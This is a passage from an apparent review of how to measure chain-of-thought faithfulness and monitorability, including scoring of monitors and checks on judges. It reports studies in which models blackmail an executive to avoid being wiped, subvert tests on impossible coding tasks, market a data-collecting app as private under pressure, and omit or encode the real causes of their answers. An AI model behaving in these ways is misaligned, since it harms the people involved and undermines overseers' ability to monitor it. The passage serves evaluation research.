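Bogdan and colleagues also measure the effect of a sentence on a later statement $F$:

$$P(F \text{ appears} \mid S_i) - P(F \text{ appears} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i).$$

They applied this to later sentences in the reasoning, but $F$ could also be a statement on the page, such as a warning about airport queues. The score is then the difference between two behaviour rates, and the tester can use a judge model instead of embeddings to decide whether the warning appears.

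Testing every sentence takes a lot of compute. The chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so generating 100 continuations from each sentence would take roughly 30 million tokens per chain. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticises resampling for the amount of compute it needs and instead fits a causal model of how each part of a chain affects the later parts. A tester who doubts one stated reason can use less compute by resampling only from the sentence that gives it.

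### When the model returns to the idea later

When a tester cuts a model's reasoning just before a sentence and has the model continue from there, the model may still make the same point ten sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call a sentence resilient if its content keeps reappearing. To measure this, they search the new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the two are similar enough, they cut again at that point and repeat. The resilience score is the number of rounds before the content no longer reappears.

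They then calculate importance using only continuations in which the content never returns:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\left[p(A'_i \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \geq i) \,\|\, p(A_i)\right].$$

They applied these measures to a simulated scenario from Anthropic. A model plays an email assistant called Alex, which learns from its inbox that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. A judge model sorted each free-text response into one of six categories, including explicit blackmail, veiled threats and acceptance of the shutdown, and the researchers used the distribution over these categories as the outcome variable.

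Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had little effect. They disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind, and their importance, measured as a divergence, was only 0.001 to 0.003. If half of the responses were blackmail, a divergence of 0.003 would correspond to a change of about four percentage points. Inserting extra statements about self-preservation also left the blackmail rate almost unchanged. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had a larger effect.

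The large result for planning is partly due to how the effect is measured. If the original sentence is a plan to threaten Kyle with exposure, continuations that never return to this plan are largely ones in which the model decided on something else, so they will contain less blackmail. Because selecting continuations this way would tend to exaggerate an effect, the near-zero result for self-preservation is more convincing than the large one for planning.

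Even so, the experiment tested statements about survival, not the motive itself. The emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt, and a model could act on them without writing that it wanted to survive. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and do not claim it settles whether self-preservation plays a role.

### Why handwritten sentences can mislead

A tester could also insert a reason, rather than remove one, and see whether the output changes. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives, and measured how much the rate of blackmail changed. They did the same in a whistleblowing scenario. Some of the sentences were handwritten, and others came from another model or from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they had the model generate many next sentences at the point of insertion and chose ones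 with the intended meaning.

Handwritten and borrowed sentences mostly had effects close to zero. Sentences the model generated on the spot had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. In one case, the researchers added "Actually, I'm not sure about this" just after the model had noted that only Kyle could start the wipe, and the model went on discussing Kyle's keycard without responding to it. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next stretch of reasoning 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for generated ones.

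A language model continues from the text it is given, whoever wrote it, so the difference in effect between handwritten and generated sentences must come from their content and wording. A generated sentence fits its context better, but it may also contain an extra detail that changes the outcome, so the comparison doesn't prove that doubt or ethical concern has a large effect by itself. It does show that a failed handwritten edit is weak evidence that an idea is unimportant.

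Longer insertions can have a strong effect even when they come from another context. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt for one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, then measured the probability of the agent's next action. The action that matched the inserted reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the action that matched the prompt. This held even with only the first tenth of the reasoning.

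### Hints that build up without a mention

Macar and colleagues also used borrowed reasoning to study hints that a chain of thought never mentions. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions that included a professor's opinion favoring a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions where the hint had an effect, they picked one chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then placed the first $i$ sentences of this chain after the same question without the hint, generated 100 continuations, and recorded how often the model gave the hinted answer.

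That share usually rose gradually as they included more of the chain, with no jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider a step. Across all of their chains, the word "Wait", which often marks a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the hint.

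Zaman and Srivastava had already transplanted whole chains and shown that written reasoning can carry the influence of an unmentioned hint. The new experiment also measures where in the chain that influence builds up. However, all of its chains ended at the hinted answer. A chain that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would probably also push the model further towards that answer with each added sentence. Testers should transplant unhinted chains like this too, to find out how much of the rise is due to the hint.

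The same design works for the sister's opinion that the family should fly. The tester includes her opinion in the prompt and collects reasoning in which the model doesn't mention it. The tester then removes her opinion from the prompt, adds progressively longer portions of that reasoning after the request, and counts how many of the finished pages recommend flying.

In a study of job applications, Macar and colleagues spread the resampling over many chains instead of concentrating it on a few. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, a yes-or-no outcome. They generated 500 chains for each résumé and name, resampled once from every sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified, for example, made a yes less likely.

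They also compared names suggesting a Black woman with names suggesting a white man. On average, the kinds of sentences in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions, although models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such reasoning. This figure comes from a regression that was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés, so it is weaker evidence of causation than the resampling.

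### Starting the model on flawed reasoning

*RFEval* asks whether a model's answer follows from its reasoning after someone has tampered with it. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, proceed as follows:

1. The model reasons about a question and answers it.
2. In a second run, the researchers begin the model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a particular wrong answer, and the model continues from there. Another model, o3, wrote these arguments.
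3. A judge model reads the reasoning, any explanation and the answer from both runs, and assigns each a stance from a fixed list, such as "true" or "false".
4. The judge checks whether the stance stays the same throughout each output. A change is allowed if the model identifies what was wrong with the earlier reasoning.

Write $\chi(o)$ and $\chi(o')$ for whether the normal and the altered output pass this consistency check. Write $S(r)$ and $S(a)$ for the stances of the original reasoning and answer, and $S(r_{\text{new}})$ and $S(a')$ for those the model writes after the flawed argument. The reasoning has a causal effect, $\kappa$, if either stance changes:

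$$\kappa = \left[S(r_{\text{new}}) \neq S(r) \ \text{or}\ S(a') \neq S(a)\right].$$

The model counts as faithful on the question if $\chi(o)$, $\chi(o')$ and $\kappa$ are all 1. The test includes a question only if the flawed argument opposes the stance of the model's original reasoning.

Across 12 open models and 7,186 questions, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. These are the averages by task:

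| Task | Possible stances | Questions that counted | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Passes all the tests, or not | 63% | 24% |
| Mathematics | An option or an exact answer | 87% | 28% |
| Understanding a passage | One of the listed descriptions | 91% | 52% |
| Reading a table | Claim supported, or not | 75% | 58% |
| Reviewing a paper | Acceptable, or not | 47% | 58% |
| Logic | True or false | 74% | 58% |
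| Legal decisions | One of the listed options | 75% | 70% |

The judge could also assign "I don't know" on any task.

In most failures, the model became inconsistent after the tampering. For example, it might continue the flawed argument and then give the correct answer without explaining the switch. Han and colleagues suggest that maths and code encourage these silent corrections because the model has to fix even a single error before it can finish, whereas a legal question allows several defensible arguments.

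Larger models did not consistently score higher. The score rose from 42% for Qwen3-8B to 73% for Qwen3-32B, but fell from 32% for the smaller gpt-oss model to 28% for the larger one. Training had a more consistent effect. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the score in two model families, from 60% to 46% in one and from 61% to 51% in the other.

The definition can count a model as unfaithful even when it explains exactly why it rejected an argument. Suppose a model first answers B, and the researchers then start it on a flawed argument for C. If it points out the flaw and answers B again, its output is consistent, but neither stance has changed, so $\kappa$ is 0. Han and colleagues report that missing causal effects caused fewer failures than inconsistency, so this does not account for most of the unfaithful results.

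Many gpt-oss and Magistral outputs became inconsistent at the point where the inserted text ended and the model continued. These models may have been ignoring text that did not fit their usual reasoning, as happened with the handwritten sentences in the blackmail scenario. If so, a low score would be weak evidence of how they use their own reasoning.

The fixed list of stances is the main obstacle to using *RFEval* for free text. The benchmark includes code, but it reduces each program to whether it passes all the tests. If the flawed argument leads a model to choose a different algorithm that also passes, the answer's stance stays the same. The benchmark also reduces each paper review to a verdict on whether the paper is acceptable, which leaves out every criticism in the review.

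For travel advice, a tester could define a separate stance for each decision, such as whether to take the train and whether to book early. The tester should also sample many pages with and without the flawed argument, because *RFEval* compares only one of each. A third batch, starting from a paraphrase of the model's own reasoning, would provide a harmless edit for comparison.

### What a reader can infer from the reasoning

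In practice, developers often want to know whether someone reading a model's written reasoning would notice that the model is cheating or acting on a bad influence. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) defines monitorability as whether a monitor, usually another language model, can predict a given property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning.

Reasoning can be informative without being complete. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The reasoning leaves out a step that the model used, but a monitor that knows the multiplication table can still follow it. OpenAI therefore tracks monitorability and treats faithfulness as important only where it affects monitorability.

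Conversely, a chain of thought might record every important step in a private shorthand or in mathematics too advanced for the monitor. The account would then be complete but useless to that monitor, though a more capable one might understand it. A monitorability score therefore depends on both the model and the monitor.

Guan and colleagues released part of a test suite that OpenAI researchers had introduced in 2025. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe its three types of test:

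- **Intervention tests** change the prompt in a way that alters the model's behaviour. The monitor has to find evidence of that influence in the reasoning.
- **Process tests** use problems that have only a few known routes to a solution, for instance through a particular theorem. If the model solves the problem, the monitor should find one of these routes.
- **Outcome-property tests** use outputs with a property that the tester can establish independently. If a coding task is impossible but the model's program passes the tests, for example, the model must have subverted them, and the monitor should find evidence of this.

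The output of the impossible coding task is free text, but the tester needs no list of acceptable programs because any program that passes is assumed to cheat. This works only if the task is truly impossible. If a program can pass without cheating, the tester will wrongly label it as cheating and, if the monitor doesn't flag it, wrongly count that as a missed detection.

### Scoring the monitor

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone. Their geometric mean is

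$$\text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}}.$$

Suppose a model cheats on 40 of 100 coding tasks. The monitor flags 30 of the 40, so its sensitivity is 0.75. It flags 6 of the 60 honest programs, so its specificity is 0.90. The g-mean is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.90} \approx 0.82$. A monitor that flagged nothing would be right on 60% of the tasks but have a g-mean of zero. A monitor that flagged everything would also have a g-mean of zero. OpenAI reports the square of the g-mean, which would be 0.675 for the first monitor. Flagging half of the tasks at random would give an expected g-mean of about 0.5 and a square of about 0.25, so anyone comparing published scores needs to know which version each paper reports.

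Intervention tests need a correction, because some of the outputs would have shown the behaviour anyway. Suppose the model recommends flying on 30% of its pages without the sister's opinion and on 60% with it. With $p_0$ and $p_1$ for these two rates, at least a share

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.6 - 0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

of the flying recommendations made with her opinion in the prompt are due to it. The OpenAI tests divide the share of these recommendations that the monitor flags by $R$, with a maximum of 1. If the monitor flags 40% of them, its corrected sensitivity is $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$.

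That figure is generous because the monitor may have flagged the wrong pages. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that it is an upper bound. If $d$ is the share that the monitor flags and $r_c$ its true sensitivity to outputs that the intervention caused, then

$$\max\left(0, \frac{d + R - 1}{R}\right) \leq r_c \leq \min\left(1, \frac{d}{R}\right).$$

In the example, 60 of the 100 pages written with the sister's opinion recommend flying, and the monitor flags 24 of those. The lower bound is zero because all 24 could be among the 30 that would have recommended flying anyway. If the monitor flagged 70% of the flying recommendations instead, the bounds would be 0.4 and 1. The two bounds are equal if the behaviour never occurs without the intervention, so a tester should choose behaviours that are rare without it.

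Random variation can also produce a misleading score. Guan and colleagues sample 30 outputs with the intervention and 30 without it. They originally kept every problem on which the behaviour was more common with the intervention, but this happens by chance about half the time when the intervention has no effect. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether the effect is large enough to keep the problem, and the other 40% to calculate the score.

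The change removed an apparent decline in monitorability during one training run. The test included a hint to answer incorrectly on purpose. As training went on, the model mostly stopped responding to the hint, and its remaining wrong answers were often ordinary mistakes, which made monitors seem to get worse at noticing deliberate ones. Under the new rule, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified late in training, so the researchers no longer report a score for that stage.

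### Results from 2026

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. According to the card, Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) discusses two possible explanations. A more capable model may need to write less, or GPT-6 Astra may have a looped design, as some people have speculated. A looped model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without words. The researchers found no evidence that small looped models were systematically less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

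This is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra, because the models were far smaller and the test was noisy. Wang and colleagues ran each question four times and kept the questions where the intervention appeared to help. If a model has a 50% chance of success with or without the intervention, the intervention will still appear to help about 36% of the time when each condition is run four times. Their score also doesn't measure specificity, so a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

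Engels and colleagues compared Gemma 4, which writes one token at a time, with DiffusionGemma, which drafts a whole block of text and revises it repeatedly. The two models were about equally monitorable, even though DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning. But the comparison excludes five intervention datasets on which at least one model hardly responded to the change in the prompt. It also lacks an outcome-property result, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one available dataset. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise found that Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size, on the process tests.

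Training can make reasoning more monitorable. Fu and colleagues trained each of three models in three ways to describe how an intervention affected its decisions, and scored each version with three monitors. The score based on the upper bound rose in all 27 combinations, and the score based on the lower bound rose in 26. The two scores could disagree on individual tasks, as when the upper-bound score rose by 12 points while the lower-bound score fell by 6.

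One example has a free-text answer. A model plays the product manager of a VPN app that is marketed as privacy-friendly but collects user data. The intervention adds that the manager's chance of promotion may suffer if the app's description doesn't highlight privacy. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B rejected deception in its reasoning but still marketed the app as private in its answer. After training, it linked this choice in its reasoning to the pressure for downloads or promotion, and all three monitors consistently detected the influence.

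The new reasoning is more informative about the pressure, but it may not be more faithful. The app was already marketed as privacy-friendly, so the model might have promoted privacy without any pressure. One of the three training methods rewards the model whenever it shows the target behaviour and attributes it to the intervention, even if the intervention made no difference. A model trained this way could learn to name an influence that did not change its behaviour. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of false attribution when they trained a model to report which information it had relied on.

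A tester can measure how often the reasoning credits the intervention for behaviour that would have occurred anyway. For travel advice, the tester can choose requests for which the model recommends the train equally often with and without the remark about loving trains. If the reasoning still cites the remark as decisive for most of these requests, a monitor reading it will report an influence that wasn't there.

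## Checking whether the measure can be trusted

Suppose a tester scores a model's explanations of its travel advice and gets an average of 0.8. The score is useful only if faithful explanations tend to score higher than unfaithful ones. Nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to check this against, but the tester can build cases where the true reason is known. The tester can also check whether the score changes with things that shouldn't affect it, such as the choice of judge.

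### Building a pair of explanations with a known answer

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, propose a test called causal diagnosticity. In one example, the model must count the fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". The answer is two. After they edit the model to treat a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture, the answer is still two, but for a different reason. An explanation that counts the countertop and the kiwifruit is now faithful, and the sensible explanation that counts the grape is unfaithful.

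The test has four steps:

1. Edit the model so that it gives the same answer for a different reason.
2. Write one explanation that fits the edited model and one that does not.
3. Score both explanations with the measure under test.
4. Repeat this for many questions and count how often the faithful explanation $e^+$ scores higher than the unfaithful one $e^-$.

With $F$ as the measure, its diagnosticity is

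$$D = \Pr\left[F(e^+) > F(e^-)\right],$$

and guessing would give 0.5. These are the results for two small models, with Qwen 2.5 7B first and Gemma 2 9B second:

| Measure | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
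| Adding a mistake | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| CC-SHAP on the reasoning | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

Only the dots measure did reliably better than guessing on every task and with both models. For the measures that edit the reasoning, the researchers recorded how far the probability of the original answer fell. When they recorded only whether the answer changed, the score for the dots measure fell from 0.83 to 0.50 for Qwen on fact-checking. A yes-or-no score often rates both explanations the same, which probably also explains the simulatability results. For free text, this is a reason to compare behaviour rates instead of checking whether a single page changed.

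The dots may not work far beyond this setup. In the main experiment, the researchers made each edit by stating the new fact in the prompt, and they used synthetic explanations instead of the tested model's own. When they changed Qwen's weights instead, the dots scored 0.50 on counting objects, even though these edits took hold better than the prompt statements had. With Qwen's own explanations, the dots scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on all four tasks, although those explanations often failed to reflect the edit. One possible reason is that when the prompt states the new fact, a measure can score well by favoring explanations that agree with the prompt.

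The edits also need checking, so the researchers compared how predictable the two explanations were to the edited model, expecting the faithful one to be more predictable. This held for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogies, so the analogy results provide little evidence about the measures. This way of testing measures also works only for those that can score a supplied explanation. It can't assess the measure that inserts a word into the input, because that measure needs the model to write a new explanation each time.

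### What the same test would need for free text

For travel advice, a tester could train two copies of a model, one to recommend the train when the budget is tight and the other to recommend it when there are small children. If a parent mentions both a tight budget and small children, both copies should recommend the train. The rationale "because of your budget" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

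To confirm that the training worked, the tester has to delete each detail from the prompt in turn. Without the budget line, the first copy should recommend the train less often, say 30% of the time instead of 90%, while the second should still recommend it about 90% of the time. The two copies should also write similar pages about everything else, because otherwise a measure that compares whole pages could tell them apart by, for example, their remarks on luggage. Their explanations should match in length and style too. This test covers only one decision on the page, and a planted rule is probably cruder than the reasons behind ordinary advice. A measure that passes may therefore still miss subtler reasons, though one that fails is unlikely to work on them.

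Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, labelled written reasoning as faithful or not without editing the model. They designed tasks in which the output shows which intermediate steps the model must have carried out. Their benchmark has 3,066 labelled chains of thought from 13 tasks and ten models. Most measures performed close to chance, and they did worse on longer chains. The best measure for whole chains had an AUROC of 0.70. A different measure was best for single steps, with an AUROC of 0.59. Neither measure's performance carried over to the other setting.

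Sun cautions that labels from both kinds of benchmark are valid only for the tasks and interventions that produced them. Still, the results consistently show that a measure's popularity is no evidence that it works. The measures also performed worse on long chains, which is a bad sign for free text, where the reasoning may include a whole draft.

### The same reasoning under different judges

Many measures rely on a judge to read the explanation, and the judge can determine the result. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, went back to the 10,276 cases from his hint tests in which a model had switched to the hinted answer. He had three systems decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

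- A keyword search with 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
- A panel of three language models voted on the cases that the keyword search had missed. The search and the panel together found 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer, found 69.7%.

The ranking of the models also changed. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 under the search and panel, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.67 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.90).

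Most of the disagreement came from two kinds of hint:

| Hint | Search and panel | Sonnet | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert professor believes the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Tags in the prompt list it as the answer key | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| It comes from unauthorized access to the key | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
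| The automatic grader expects it | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

(The keyword search's rates for the separate hints average about 82%, not 74.4%, so one of the two sets of figures must be wrong. The comparison in the table doesn't depend on them.)

With $p_o$ as the share of cases on which two judges agree and $p_e$ as the share expected if their verdicts were unrelated,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

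For the professor hint, the judges agreed on 56.5% of cases, but they would have agreed on 53.7% by chance, given how often each judge gave each verdict. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore $0.028/0.463 \approx 0.06$.

The disagreement is lopsided. With the professor hint, the search and panel credited 883 cases that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet credited only 2 that they rejected. In a typical case, the model writes that the professor suggested B and that its own careful analysis also leads to B. The keyword search finds the mention of the professor, but Sonnet treats the analysis as the stated reason and finds no statement that the professor's opinion affected the model's answer.

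Young considers both readings defensible, but Sonnet's question seems better for measuring faithfulness. These models gave a different answer without the hint, so a claim to have reached B independently is probably false, even if it mentions the professor. But Sonnet's standard may also be too loose, since it counted a vague remark about the "expected format" as a reference to tags in the prompt. The study had no human labels to show how often either judge misread the text.

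### Why free text makes the judge matter more

Young could identify the switched answers by comparing letters, so the judges disagreed only about the reasoning. With free text, a judge also has to decide whether the advice changed, and its mistakes affect which cases the tester counts.

Suppose the sister's opinion truly changes the recommendation in 40 out of 200 requests, and the explanation admits this in 30 of the 40. The correct acknowledgement rate is 75%. Now suppose a judge recognizes 90% of the real changes and wrongly sees a change in 10% of the other 160 requests. It passes on 36 real changes and 16 false ones. If 10% of the explanations without a real change credit the sister, the measured rate is

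$$\frac{0.75 \times 36 + 0.10 \times 16}{36 + 16} \approx 55\%.$$

The rate has dropped by 20 points before anyone makes a mistake in reading the explanations.

Errors that differ between the two batches are worse, because they can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose half of the pages in each batch recommend the train, but the pages written without the budget line discuss more options and confuse the judge. If the judge recognizes 90% of train recommendations in both batches but has a false-positive rate of 10% with the budget line and 30% without it, it will report train rates of 50% and 60%. Sampling more pages would only make the false difference look more certain. People can also disagree about free text, as the annotators of news summaries did in the work by Limpijankit and colleagues.

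### Whether improving one measure improves the others

If several measures track the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, test this with a method called FaithMATE:

1. Sample several chains of thought for each question.
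2. Score them with one measure and pick the best and the worst.
3. Train the model to imitate the best chain, or to prefer it over the worst.
4. Score the trained model's reasoning with all the measures.

The study used three small models and two sets of questions, one on science and one on logic. Four of the six measures edit the reasoning by cutting it short, adding a mistake, paraphrasing it or replacing it with dots. A fifth, CC-SHAP, was used only for evaluation because it takes so much computation. The sixth erases the knowledge behind one reasoning step from the model's weights and checks whether the answer changes.

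Training on one of the four editing measures improved another in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. Chance alone would produce about 36 improvements in each set. Training on the erasure measure improved the other measures more consistently, in 24 of 30 and 23 of 25 cases, respectively.

Improving a model's score on one measure can worsen its score on another. Training on added mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this happens because a model scores well on added mistakes if its answer changes when its reasoning does, but scores well on paraphrasing if its answer stays the same. When they combined a Llama model trained on early answering with one trained on dots, the early-answering score rose from 0.12 to 0.38, but the paraphrasing score moved from −0.022 to −0.040, further from its ideal value of zero.

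Two measures that rise together may be tracking something other than faithfulness. On the science questions, every trained version also became more accurate, and reasoning that leads more firmly to its answer could raise several scores at once. Accuracy can't explain everything, because it barely changed on average on the logic questions, where gains carried over from one measure to another at least as often. Sun and colleagues say they test how far the measures agree under training and do not verify that any of them is valid.

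They also say they kept to multiple-choice questions because the existing measures require observable changes in the answer, and applying them to open-ended tasks would be "non-trivial". The erasure measure has a further problem with code and mathematics, where suppressing a number or an operator may disrupt the same operation in unrelated examples. They left out hint tests because Young found them sensitive to the choice of judge. So there is no comparable evidence on whether measures for free text agree with each other.

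### How much one score can support

Two reasonable measures of faithfulness could support opposite conclusions about brevity. In Anthropic's hint tests, reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, which might suggest that unfaithful reasoning tends to be longer. Another measure could be how much hidden information a model can pack into a text of a given length. Short reasoning might look less faithful by that measure, because a model trained to be brief might learn to choose its words more carefully and so hide more in each of them. Nobody has shown that models do this, and a longer text has more room for hidden messages.

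Written reasoning can be unfaithful in at least three ways. The model may have chosen its answer beforehand and written a justification that leaves out the real cause. It may do useful calculations while writing without writing down the results. Or it may encode information in its choice of words that an ordinary reader can't detect. A hint test provides evidence about omitted causes but almost none about unwritten calculations or coded messages, so a good score does not support the general claim that a model's reasoning is faithful.

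Running every available test would not fully justify that claim either. Some tests put a model in situations it would never encounter in use, and no readable text could record everything the model computes. Some of what goes unrecorded is harmless, such as choosing a rhyme before writing the line. Measuring monitorability instead doesn't solve the problem, because a reader can sometimes predict an action from reasoning that conceals the worst reason for it.

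A narrower claim that includes the limits of the evidence is easier to defend. For example, a tester might report that when a professor's opinion changed 12 named models' answers to a set of multiple-choice questions, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that their reasoning presented the opinion as a reason 54% of the time.

### A procedure for checking a measure

Suppose a tester measures the faithfulness of a stated reason by deleting it from the travel request and recording how far the train rate falls. Six checks show whether the resulting scores deserve any trust:

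1. Make an edit that should do nothing. The tester changes the color of the suitcase in 100 requests and compares the pages before and after each edit. At the usual 5% threshold, about 5 of the 100 comparisons should be significant. If 15 are, the measure is responding to changes of wording or to errors by the judge, and a fall after deleting the budget line may mean no more than that.

2. Score rationales that belong to other outputs. The tester takes a reason from the explanation of another page, chooses a request that also contains that detail, and scores it in place of the real reason. For a highlight, a random passage of the same length will do. If the swapped rationales score as well as the real ones, the measure is not responding to what the rationale claims. An explanation by another model makes a harder comparison, but a tie is then less damning, because both models may have had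 the same reason.

3. Plant a cause that matters. The tester trains or instructs the model to recommend the train on tight budgets, confirms that it does, and scores a true and a false explanation for each of 50 requests. A measure that guessed would prefer the true one in 33 or more of the 50 less than 2% of the time. A result near 25 is a failure, and a result well below 25 suggests that the measure rewards the wrong thing. If the planted rule did not change the model's behaviour, the check has shown nothing about the measure.

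4. Bring in a second judge and a human sample. Both judges read all the pages and explanations, and people label perhaps 200 of them without knowing which pages came from edited requests. The sample should include cases on which the judges agree, since both may make the same mistake. The warning signs are a changed ranking of models, as with Qwen3.5-27B, or a judge that makes more errors in one batch than in the other. People can settle whether a page recommends the train and whether its explanation cites the budget. They can't settle whether the budget was the cause.

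5. Repeat the analysis with a second outcome measure. Besides the train rate, the tester might use a checklist of the page's main recommendations. If one explanation looks better by the train rate and worse by the checklist, the tester should find out which part of the page accounts for the difference before reporting either result.

6. Report what the test left unmeasured. Suppose 200 pages came with explanations, but only 120 gave a reason that the tester could delete, and 96 of those passed. "80% faithful" describes the 120. For all 200, the figure could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. The report should also list the decisions on the page that nobody tested and the possible causes that nobody varied. The failure here is a headline that covers more than the test did.

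Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, report both a passed check and a failed one. They used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Deleting these shared features from the direct run substantially lowered the probability of the answer. This result clearly passed the comparison with random choices, since deleting the same number of other active features at random had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the overall size of the change.

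Their two kinds of outcome measure agreed much less well. One measured how similar the active features were in the two runs, and the other measured how far the answer's probability fell when the shared features were missing. Among cases with above-median similarity, only 54% had an above-median fall, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Reporting only the similarity would have shown good agreement between the reasoning and the answer, but almost nothing about which cases had a strong causal link.
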